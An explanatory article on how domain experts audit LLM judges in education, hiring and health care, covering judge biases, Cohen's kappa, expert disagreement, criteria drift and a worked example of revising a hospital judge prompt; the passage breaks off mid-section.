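# Expert auditing of LLM judgments in education, hiring and health care

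## LLM judges and the experts who audit them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM instructed to score, rank, or pass or fail work by a person or another model. LLM judges are appealing mostly because they are fast and cost little, but also because Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80 percent of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for a dental hygiene chatbot, cites this early result as background.

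An LLM judge's mistakes are more serious in education, hiring and health care than in general chat, because they can deprive someone of a fair grade, a job or proper treatment. This is why there is interest in having teachers, recruiters and clinicians check its judgments.

Whoever sets up an LLM judge writes a judge prompt containing the instructions, the criteria and often a few worked examples. The criteria usually form a rubric, a list of points for scoring the work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the main types of judge. A judge can assess one item at a time, compare a pair or rank a list. It can work with or without a reference answer, and several judges can vote as a jury.

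In essay grading, an LLM judge does roughly what a human marker does. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares LLM scores with a consensus score from human raters, under holistic rubrics (one mark for the whole essay) and analytic rubrics (a separate mark for each quality). In that paper, a judge is well aligned only if it agrees closely with the raters and its average error is near zero, because a judge can rank essays sensibly and still mark all of them too low.

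Résumé screening works on a similar scale. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine LLMs scored candidates from 1 to 10 on a CV, a cover letter or both. Each of the ten job advertisements had fifty candidates, and eleven LLMs wrote a cover letter for every candidate. The researchers could therefore change which LLM wrote the letter while keeping the candidate the same.

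In health care, the LLM judge often evaluates another model's output. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), LLM judges check chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The seven criteria include whether the reply validates a delusion and whether it omits a referral to help.

### Known judge errors

Researchers have documented many ways LLM judges go wrong, and four come up very often. A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of the order in which they appear. It may favour longer answers regardless of content, or rate a fluent answer as correct when it is wrong. It may also favour text that it wrote itself or that resembles its own.

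The size of the order bias depends on the judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge without order bias would pick the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, off by 0.2 percentage points. The small model Qwen 3 8B did worst, off by 19.2 points, so one position won about 69 percent of its comparisons. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* avoids order bias by scoring each answer in a separate prompt. Norman and colleagues also found almost no length bias in any of the 21 judges, far less than studies from 2023 reported. But they tested only one rubric, and they warn against assuming that length bias has gone away elsewhere.

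Fluency is harder to control for. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes judges that rewarded well-written clinical text despite factual errors and took tidy organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for professional competence.

LLM judges' preference for their own output has its clearest consequences in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, using mostly models from 2024. Candidates whose résumés came from the same LLM as the judge were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Pagan and colleagues found a smaller effect with newer models and with every applicant using an LLM. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 well-matched candidates lost their places to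 weaker ones. That figure reflects both self-preference and a general preference for some writing models over others. No recruiter rated the candidates, and "well-matched" means only that the text of the résumé resembled the job advertisement.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases and reports that bias remains common even in strong judges.

Running the judge again will not expose errors of this kind. Qwen 3 8B had the worst order bias in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but it scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts on repeated runs. Adding more judges does not settle the question either, because several LLMs can agree and all be wrong. Checking the verdicts requires an outside standard, which in practice means the judgment of people who know the field.

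### Two jobs called "human in the loop"

"Human in the loop" means that a person reviews or can change a system's judgments before or after they take effect. The phrase covers two very different jobs.

Experts can audit an LLM judge by comparing a chosen sample of its decisions with their own, then using the result to measure and correct the judge's performance. This benefits future cases, but a pupil whose essay falls outside the sample gets no individual check.

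The experts' other job is to review individual decisions before they take effect. A teacher looks at the proposed grade, or a recruiter at the proposed rejection, and can overrule it. Some laws now require this for certain decisions. The review protects the person concerned if the reviewer examines the decision carefully. But the organisation learns nothing from it about how often the LLM judge errs unless someone collects the overrulings.

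Researchers use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Chehbouni and colleagues list a judge "with a human in the loop" as one type of evaluator, next to single judges and juries. In *The Stability Trap*, a study of LLM judges for human resources software, Shergadwala (2026), of the software company Workday, applies the phrase to experts who check the rubric before the judge scores anything. An employer or school that promises a human in the loop therefore commits to very little unless it says what the human will do.

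The two jobs also fail in different ways. An audit goes wrong when the sample is too small or leaves out the difficult cases. The main risk in individual review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The reviewer typically sees the model's score first and has many other cases to get through. An auditor can avoid much of this bias by labelling each item before looking at the judge's verdict, though plenty of audits could be set up too carelessly to gain this advantage.

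Li and colleagues favour having LLM judges handle routine assessments and send uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. When the model's own confidence decides which cases go to a person, this is called confidence routing. It catches errors only if the model is unsure about the cases it gets wrong, and there is little evidence on whether it is. Norman and colleagues did not test this because most providers do not disclose the token probabilities (the model's internal odds for each word) they would have needed. Experts therefore also need to audit decisions the model is confident about.

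### The audit cycle

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and an LLM judge passes or fails each answer. An audit of that judge repeats a cycle of seven steps.

The judge and the experts have to apply the same written rubric. Not all studies do this. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval, a standard collection of human-rated summaries. The original raters had a definition of "fluency". One paper used it, another substituted its own and the third gave none. The papers also changed the rating scale. These differences make agreement or disagreement with the human ratings hard to interpret. In Shergadwala's stricter procedure, an LLM drafts yes/no questions and experts check each one. Graded scales from 1 to 5 are not allowed. He also advises using ordinary code to check anything it can verify, such as a word limit.

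**Scoring by the LLM judge.** The clinic keeps every verdict along with the judge's stated reason, though that reason may be unreliable. In Shergadwala's repeated runs, the verdicts matched more than 99 percent of the time, but the justifications on counting tasks matched as little as 19 percent. For example, the judge would pass a text for being under the word limit but give a different word count on each run.

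**Experts label a sample.** An expert annotator, here a clinician, decides whether each sampled answer should pass. This decision is the reference label against which the judge's verdict is compared. The annotator's expertise matters. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 LLMs on 20 datasets and found that, on graded ratings, the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts and LLMs may both rely on surface features. The models are old by now, but cheap labels from lay people could still make a judge look better than it is.

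More than one expert should label at least part of the sample, because experts disagree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians who rated the same 50 chatbot responses agreed only moderately. Li and colleagues mention a judge that matched at least one expert on 83 percent of items and the majority of experts on 51 percent. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on how the reference label is chosen. Deciding how many items to label is also harder when errors are rare.

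For every mismatch, the clinician notes which way the judge erred and why. Without the reason, the person who maintains the prompt can't tell what to change. For example, the note "Should fail: recommends ibuprofen to a patient who mentioned kidney disease" points to a missing criterion, that an answer must take account of conditions the patient has disclosed.

**Revising the judge prompt** means rewriting its instructions, adding a criterion or adding an example. People sometimes call this "retraining the prompt", which is misleading because no training takes place and the model stays the same. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on labelled examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone can read a revised prompt and undo the changes. Fine-tuning requires a stock of expert labels and someone able to train the model, and nobody can tell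 what the model has learned by reading its weights. However, Li and colleagues note that a hospital that is not allowed to send patient data to an outside company can run a small fine-tuned judge on its own machines. In their review, 132 of the 134 studies used prompting and only 10 used fine-tuning.

Rewording a judge's prompt can change its behaviour considerably. Li and colleagues report that "ExaminerGPT", a judge in the medical education literature, graded leniently until its users explicitly told it to mark more strictly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured the effect more systematically by having ten LLMs mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were false passes. Detailed prompts lowered this share by 28.9 percentage points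 compared with minimal ones but hardly changed accuracy, so they mostly exchanged false passes for false fails. A clinic might want that exchange, but a school that uses the judge to decide who passes a course might not.

The experts' own standards can shift as well while they read (criteria drift), so a revision may be chasing a moving target.

The clinic has to set aside some expert-labelled answers at the start, keep them away from whoever revises the prompt, and retest the revised prompt on this held-out set. A prompt rewritten to fix twenty particular mistakes will probably fix those twenty, but only a test on answers that nobody looked at during the rewriting can show whether it does better on others.

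Audits need repeating because companies that host LLMs update them, sometimes without announcing it. For this reason, Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. Patients may also start asking about things the first sample didn't cover. An announced change of model calls for a new audit too. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, switching the model moved leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, about twice the effect of changing the prompt.

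Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language generation papers in which fewer than 8 percent of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Say that the clinic's sample has 100 answers, and that the judge and the clinician decide as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Clinician passes | Clinician fails | Total |
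|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Judge fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two decisions match. Here they match on 80 plus 5 of the 100 items, or 85 percent, which sounds good.

Much of that would have come about by luck. The judge passes 90 percent of answers and the clinician 85 percent. If each handed out passes at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5 percent of the time. They would agree on 78 percent of answers without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

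κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement between human annotators, though many textbooks, it notes, set the minimum at 0.80. The clinic's judge scored well below both thresholds.

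The judge did worse on the answers that the clinician failed. It caught 5 of the 15 and passed the other ten, which the clinician considered unfit for patients. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the clinician on 85 of the 100 answers, but its kappa would be zero. High agreement can therefore hide the errors that the clinic set up the judge to find, because bad answers are rare and the good ones dominate the average.

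Such gaps occur in real data. Li and colleagues describe a study with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and across the ten studies whose kappas they compare, the range is 0.59 to 0.88. In the psychosis study, the three judges reached kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus. Kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a judge with a respectable overall kappa can still do badly on a single criterion.

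When nearly all labels fall on one side, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so a low value may partly reflect the lopsided labels. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* gives this as a partial explanation for the kappa of 0.47 between its two independent clinicians. For essay marks, plain kappa also treats small and large disagreements alike, so researchers mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, as *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) explains. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a mark that is two points off counts four times as much as one that is one point off.

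Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails. If the 10 and the 5 in the clinic's table were swapped, so that the judge wrongly failed ten answers and wrongly passed five, kappa would still be 0.32, but the judge would clearly be safer for patients. The difference is worth checking because LLM judges in several of these studies tended to be too lenient. On the 50 responses in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, three of the four judges called significantly more responses appropriate than the human consensus did, although the study's author was one of the human raters. An audit report should give all four cells of the table, or at least the share of the items failed by experts that the judge also failed.

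*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that closely resembles the invented one. In the study, 14 LLMs checked feedback that other LLMs had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback, which took about 200 hours for five of the six models that wrote it, and about 7.5 percent of it was invalid. Most judges recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but typically less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91 percent of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passed everything, which would be right about 92.5 percent of the time.

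Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5 percent, but wrongly rejected about one valid item in six. Jain and colleagues also tried a veto, under which any four of the 14 judges could fail an item. That caught 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, against 19.2 percent for a simple majority vote. The experts' labels revealed these rates, which nobody could have learned from the judges' overall accuracy. The results come from one task and from models that have since been replaced, and current judges may well do better.

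## Dietitians and psychologists compared with LLM judges

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with experts in diet and mental health. Advice in these fields leaves more room for opinion than feedback on a faulty program, where experts can usually settle a dispute by running the program. An LLM judge that disagrees with a psychologist is therefore not necessarily wrong.

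Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to each of 25 items in their own field. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo had written the answers, and GPT-4, the LLM judge, chose between the same pairs of answers. All three are OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, so GPT-4's rates of agreement with the experts are a poor guide to how a current judge would do.

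### How often the judge and the experts agreed

The researchers ran the judge with and without an expert persona, an instruction to judge as a dietitian or psychologist would.

| Share of matching choices | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and judge, no persona | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and judge, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 68 and 64 percent, which a reader could easily take for the judge's performance without the expert persona. Telling a judge to act as an expert adds no information about dietetics to the prompt, and the study gives no real reason to think it helps. The persona added four percentage points in each field, which is one item out of 25.

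If choices split evenly between the two answers, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement. After correcting for chance, the 68 and 64 percent agreement between experts and LLM judges would correspond to Cohen's kappas of 0.36 and 0.28, and the experts' agreement with each other to 0.50 and 0.44. All four values are below 0.60, the lower of the two common minimums for agreement between human annotators.

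The sample is small, so even these figures are uncertain. If 68 percent means 17 of 25 items, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 83 percent. That range includes both the 50 percent expected from coin tossing and the rate at which the dietitians agreed with each other. The difference between dietetics and mental health again amounts to one item.

Szymanski and colleagues also asked about individual aspects of quality, such as clarity, and agreement varied by aspect. Each aspect's agreement rate is based on only about ten items, so one changed verdict would change it by about ten points. The rates are therefore too imprecise to determine which aspects can safely be left to an LLM judge.

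Lay users agreed with the judge 80 percent of the time, more often than the experts did. This fits the earlier finding by Bavaresco and colleagues that models' ratings are closer to those of non-experts. A company that checked its nutrition judge against ordinary users would have seen roughly the agreement rate that made LLM judges popular for general chat, and would have had no reason to consult a dietitian.

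### What experts noticed and models missed

The written reasons for the choices show that some disagreement arose because the judge tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. A dietitian's idea of clarity involves more than length. The judge's tendency resembles the length bias that the computer scientist Xiangliang Zhang describes in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Can We Trust AI to Judge*, though Norman and colleagues found little of that bias in newer judges.

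A later study from the same group, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), looks directly at what experts want from an answer. Five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five LLMs wrote evaluation criteria for three tasks in each field. They first wrote criteria after reading only the task, then revised them after reading three chatbot answers. The examples below paraphrase some of the results.

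| Task | Expert | Lay user | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar and its possible effects |
| Advise on weight loss | Leave out specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Give examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
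| Respond to an algebra mistake | Tell the student that they divided where they should have subtracted | Point out anything wrong and ask questions to re-teach it | Use suitable notation and step-by-step calculations |

The LLM's criterion for weight loss sounds sensible but leaves the judge to work out which diets are harmful, while the dietitian's criterion names some. This difference mattered because one of the chatbot answers the participants read recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling (alternating between high and low carbohydrate intake). A dietitian added a criterion excluding both, but the LLMs did not flag either.

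Omissions are even harder for a model to spot. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about follow-up questions, because they wanted the chatbot to ask about a person's history and preferences before giving advice. The LLMs wrote none, then or later. They wrote twice as many initial criteria as the dietitians about dietary information, a topic already mentioned in the task. The best argument for using specialists is that a good dietitian knows what an answer should include even when neither the question nor the answer mentions it, whereas the models mostly based their criteria on the text they were given.

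Some of the new criteria contradicted each other. One LLM's criterion required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. In algebra, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while an LLM's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed. Neither side had a fact wrong in either case, but the experts were thinking about what a patient or pupil could use, and the models rewarded completeness, much as GPT-4 had treated detail as clarity.

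Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any model output. An LLM that writes criteria after reading an answer may turn the answer's mistakes into the standard. Reading answers can influence people too. Before the dietitians read the chatbot's answers, they wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2. Some of this increase may be useful criteria drift, since it is hard to think of every fault in advance, but some may just be a reaction to three particular answers.

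However, the researchers never tested whether the experts' criteria led an LLM judge to give better scores, which is a large gap in the study. They also used LLMs from 2024 with one deliberately minimal prompt. If asked, a current model might well provide numerical thresholds and list likely omissions.

In mental health, the evidence on LLM judges' errors is mixed. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) describes a judge that was too lenient. The judge gave credit for empathy when a reply contained only a stock phrase of sympathy. When scoring how well a model had assessed a user's risk, it sometimes counted the model's internal reasoning, which the user would never have seen, as part of the reply. A clinician might be the first to notice this error, but anyone could fix it by removing the reasoning before the reply goes to the judge.

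The LLM judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) was probably too strict. Two experts and the LLM each decided whether the counsellor's side of 100 dialogues was harmful. The LLM flagged 91.5 to 95.2 percent of the dialogues that the experts called harmful. It agreed with the experts 77.9 to 86.8 percent of the time, which *MHSafeEval* describes as strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Where agreement was lowest, about 22 of every 100 verdicts differed. At most nine of those could have been harmful dialogues that the LLM missed, so the rest must have been dialogues that the LLM flagged and the experts accepted.

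Newer judges can do much better with narrower questions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen and Kimi each answered one yes/no question at a time, such as whether a reply labels the user delusional. Each criterion came with a clinical rationale. The kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, well above what GPT-4's choices could plausibly have reached in the 2024 study. The models had improved, but the task had also changed from picking a favourite to checking for a particular fault, and nobody has separated the two effects. If the narrower questions account for much of the gain, experts may be more useful for writing criteria than for rating answers.

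### Experts in a development team

Getting usable criteria from experts takes a lot of work. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks in 2025 as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). The experts came mainly from the university's teaching centre, where consultants give lecturers this kind of advice in person.

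The three developers first drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found the result too generic. One rated the draft six out of ten and guessed that experts could raise it to about nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who read chatbot answers next to the LLM judge's scores and reworded the criteria where they disagreed.

The experts could not rerun the judge during the workshop to see the effect of new wording, so their changes stayed small. Some also lost track of the task and kept assessing the chatbot instead of the criteria that the judge would use to assess it. One expert suggested making changes live and seeing how the scores changed, which seems an obvious improvement.

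The team later asked experts to rate chatbot answers to compare their ratings with the judge's. For every rating, an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason. This soon proved too tedious, and the developers took over the rating. They felt the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They tried different judge prompts until the judge's rankings came closer to the experts' rankings and their own.

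This shortcut is understandable, but it weakens the audit. Part of the reference standard became the developers' idea of what an expert would say, and comparing the judge with those ratings can't reveal a mistake that the developers and the judge share. The developers also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most answers got a perfect score on it. That makes sense for telling two chatbots apart, but it could be dangerous in a safety check, because a criterion that nearly every answer meets may be the one that matters most when an answer fails it.

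Consultants who normally advised lecturers instead supplied data and, in the workshops, helped with the design. The team recruited 18 experts to type replies to a simulated lecturer, which produced more than 130 dialogues. It then generated 1,000 artificial dialogues modelled on these to train the chatbot. One expert remarked on giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take the expert's job. The same expert found the prompts repetitive and could get through only two or three conversations at a time.

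Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether the team will use their work for training, evaluation or deployment, and letting them review that use regularly. The experts in this study trusted the project because colleagues at their own university ran it, and they said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial one. A company that sells grading or screening software may therefore find it harder to recruit experts. However, the study covered only one team, and the researcher who observed the team was also a member of it.

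### Whether experts agree with each other

An LLM judge's disagreement with experts doesn't show that the experts are needed unless the experts agree with each other reasonably well and their reasons relate to whether the advice is good.

In a 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues, two dietitians chose the same answer 75 percent of the time, and the LLM judge with an expert persona matched the dietitians 68 percent of the time. The gap is about two items out of 25, so the judge may have done nearly as well as another dietitian would have.

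This may flatter the judge. Suppose that on every item there is one answer that dietitians as a group prefer, and that each dietitian independently picks it with probability *q*. Two dietitians agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.75, which gives *q* ≈ 0.85.

A typical dietitian would then match the group's preferred answer about 85 percent of the time. If the researchers compared the judge with such a pooled choice, the fair benchmark for its 68 percent is closer to 85 than to 75. The same calculation for the psychologists gives about 83 percent, compared with the judge's 64. The researchers do not state in the paper how they combined the experts' choices, so the true gap in dietetics could be from two to about four items.

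Experts can disagree far more than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. All three used the same rubric, which had eight factors covering safety and quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. By another measure, agreement on one factor was worse than chance.

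The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage, and least about ADHD. The differences were consistent, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by their different clinical priorities, which were safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a score that matches nobody's clinical approach, and that adding more raters would not help. The study shows that certified experts with a shared rubric can fail to agree, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is.

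Other experts also disagree, even when their criteria are very specific. In the 2026 study of evaluation criteria, one maths teacher did not want the chatbot to describe what the discriminant does, but another wanted its implications included. The discriminant is the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many solutions an equation has.

Disagreement of this kind is a reason not to treat one expert's verdict as the truth, but it doesn't make an LLM judge a better choice. An LLM judge that scores replies to suicidal users also has to favour either caution or engagement, and unless its prompt specifies which, it will favour one that nobody chose. A clinic would do better to have its clinicians debate which to favour, write the answer into the rubric, and record the cases on which they still disagree.

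### Whether expert reasons track quality

The 2024 study's only measure of quality is the experts' own choices, so any disagreement between the experts and the judge counts against the judge. The study cannot show that people who followed the dietitians' preferred answers would have eaten better, or that the psychologists' preferred replies would have helped anyone.

Training and experience do not guarantee accurate judgment. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. However, predicting suicide is harder than choosing between two written answers, and a clinician who can't do it may still recognise a dangerous reply.

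Precise criteria can be doubtful too. One dietitian wanted the chatbot to set daily fluid intake for a person with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, at half an ounce per pound of body weight. This reads more like a rule of thumb than a clinical guideline, and the researchers did not check it. An LLM judge would apply it to every patient as consistently as it would a sound rule.

The case for experts is therefore stronger when their reasons can be checked. If a dietitian objects that an answer recommends carb cycling, a colleague can look up the evidence and decide whether the objection holds. A colleague can also check an objection about a sugar limit or a missing question about allergies. A psychologist's preference for a warmer or more direct reply is harder to verify. It may well be right, but testing it would require evidence from patients, which neither the psychologists' choices nor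 the psychiatrists' ratings included.

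## Revising a judge's prompt from expert corrections

An expert's correction improves an LLM judge only after someone turns it into a change to the judge prompt and checks that the change works on other cases. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen to help with this. Its users changed their standards as they graded. EvalGen ran on GPT-4, which is old by now, but a newer model would not remove this problem.

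### How EvalGen works

EvalGen uses GPT-4 to propose yes/no criteria, such as a word limit or the absence of personal information, based on the instructions for the LLM whose output needs checking. The user can edit or delete these criteria and add others. GPT-4 then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, some as short computer programs and some as judge prompts. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate whose verdicts best fit the user's marks.

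Two rates determine the fit. Coverage, *C*, is the share of bad outputs that the graders fail. The false failure rate, *F*, is the share of good outputs that they fail. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of *C* and 1 − *F*, an average that stays low unless both are high:

alignment = 2*C*(1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*).

Shankar and colleagues tried this on 84 outputs, 27 of which they considered bad, from a system that extracts symptoms and medication from transcripts of calls between doctors and patients. The system was supposed to leave out personal information but did not always do so. Using marks on 16 outputs, EvalGen selected three graders that caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed a tenth of the good ones, for an alignment of 0.48. SPADE, a fully automatic tool, reached the same rates with five graders, although the researchers gave it all 84 labels. On 100 product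 descriptions, EvalGen's graders caught 73 percent of the bad ones and SPADE's caught 49 percent, but both sets wrongly failed 39 percent of the good ones.

The comparison may make EvalGen look better than it is, because the researchers who chose its criteria had also labelled the outputs. Still, it suggests that having a person choose the criteria can greatly reduce the labelling needed. But a hospital could hardly rely on graders that pass two thirds of the bad outputs.

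The researchers then watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each to check an LLM that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria, but the participants were much less sure that the finished graders matched their own marks. Their ratings of the match ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged just below 4.

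When they looked through outputs they had not marked, eight of the nine mostly inspected the ones a grader had failed. This uncovers wrong fails but not wrong passes, which are usually the more dangerous error in health care.

### Criteria drift

The ratings were low mainly because participants were unsure of their own criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said about a rule on hashtags. Shankar and colleagues call these changes in criteria "criteria drift".

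Drift is a problem for any set of labels that an expert never revisits. Suppose an expert labels 100 items and relaxes a criterion after the sixtieth. The first 60 labels follow the strict version and the last 40 follow the relaxed one, so no single rule can match them all. A judge that correctly applies the relaxed version will appear to make mistakes on the early items, and someone who trusts the labels may change a judge that was right. One participant made this worse by marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

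Relabeling the early items once the criteria have settled would help, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs raise new questions. Their study is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Its nine developers spent 40 minutes on tweets, and a physician who has read discharge summaries for twenty years may well have firmer standards. But the researchers also cite earlier work on teachers who change their rubrics while marking, and the dietitians in the 2026 study of evaluation criteria added many criteria after reading chatbot answers. Experts' criteria are therefore likely to drift somewhat too, particularly when a new model produces new kinds of output.

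### One correction from start to finish

In this invented case, a hospital uses an LLM to write discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during the stay. An LLM judge passes or fails each summary before a physician signs it. One criterion in the judge prompt reads: "The summary lists all current medicines with the correct doses."

A patient arrives with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The ward stops the naproxen she took every day for arthritis, a painkiller that can cause such bleeding. The summary lists her current medicines correctly but does not mention naproxen. The judge correctly applies the criterion as worded and passes the summary.

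During an audit, a physician reads the patient's record and the summary without seeing the verdict. She fails the summary and writes, "Ward stopped naproxen because of the bleed. Family doctor won't know and may renew it."

The person who maintains the prompt now has to decide how general the new rule should be. "Fail the summary if it does not mention naproxen" would fix this case and hardly any others. "Fail the summary if it leaves out any change in medication" would also fail summaries that leave out a drip the patient had for one night, which the family doctor rarely needs to know about. The maintainer and the physician agree on this:

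> Compare the medicines the patient took before admission with those listed at discharge. If the ward stopped one, the summary must name it and give the reason. Ignore medicines the patient received only in hospital.

The judge can apply this rule only if it receives the list of medicines from before admission. If it receives only the summary, rewording the prompt will not help, and the hospital has to give it more of the record.

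The hospital has a held-out set of 60 summaries. The physicians labelled them before anyone had thought about stopped drugs, so they have to review the summaries again under the new rule. The maintainer still does not see the set. Then the judge scores all 60 summaries with the old prompt and the new one.

| Physicians' decision | Summaries | Correct verdicts, old prompt | Correct verdicts, new prompt |
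|---|---|---|---|
| Fail: omits a stopped drug | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Fail: another reason | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Pass | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| **Total** | 60 | 47 | 50 |

Agreement rises only from 78 to 83 percent, but the judge now catches eight more of the dangerous omissions. It also misses one fault that it used to catch and wrongly fails four more good summaries. Since a physician reads every summary anyway, a wrong fail wastes a few minutes, while a missed omission could lead to a second bleed. The hospital would probably adopt the new prompt.

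The physicians look at the four new wrong fails and find that in each case the ward had paused a drug and restarted it before discharge. The maintainer could easily write an exception for paused drugs, but after using those four summaries to write it, the maintainer can no longer treat them as held out and needs new ones for the next test.

Instead of writing a rule, the hospital could have put the faulty summary into the prompt as a worked example with the verdict "fail". It could also have given a batch of corrections to a program that searches for a better prompt, or used them to train a soft prompt, which consists of numbers instead of words. Fine-tuning a grader on teachers' corrections changes the model itself rather than the prompt.

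### Hand-written revisions and a careful test

The main advantage of a written rule is that a physician can read it and object to it. But even with several hundred labelled items, a prompt reworded to fix known mistakes can overfit, meaning it corrects those mistakes but not others.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case from outside health care in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They had LLMs turn database facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. An LLM judge rated from 1 to 5 how faithful each sentence was to the facts.

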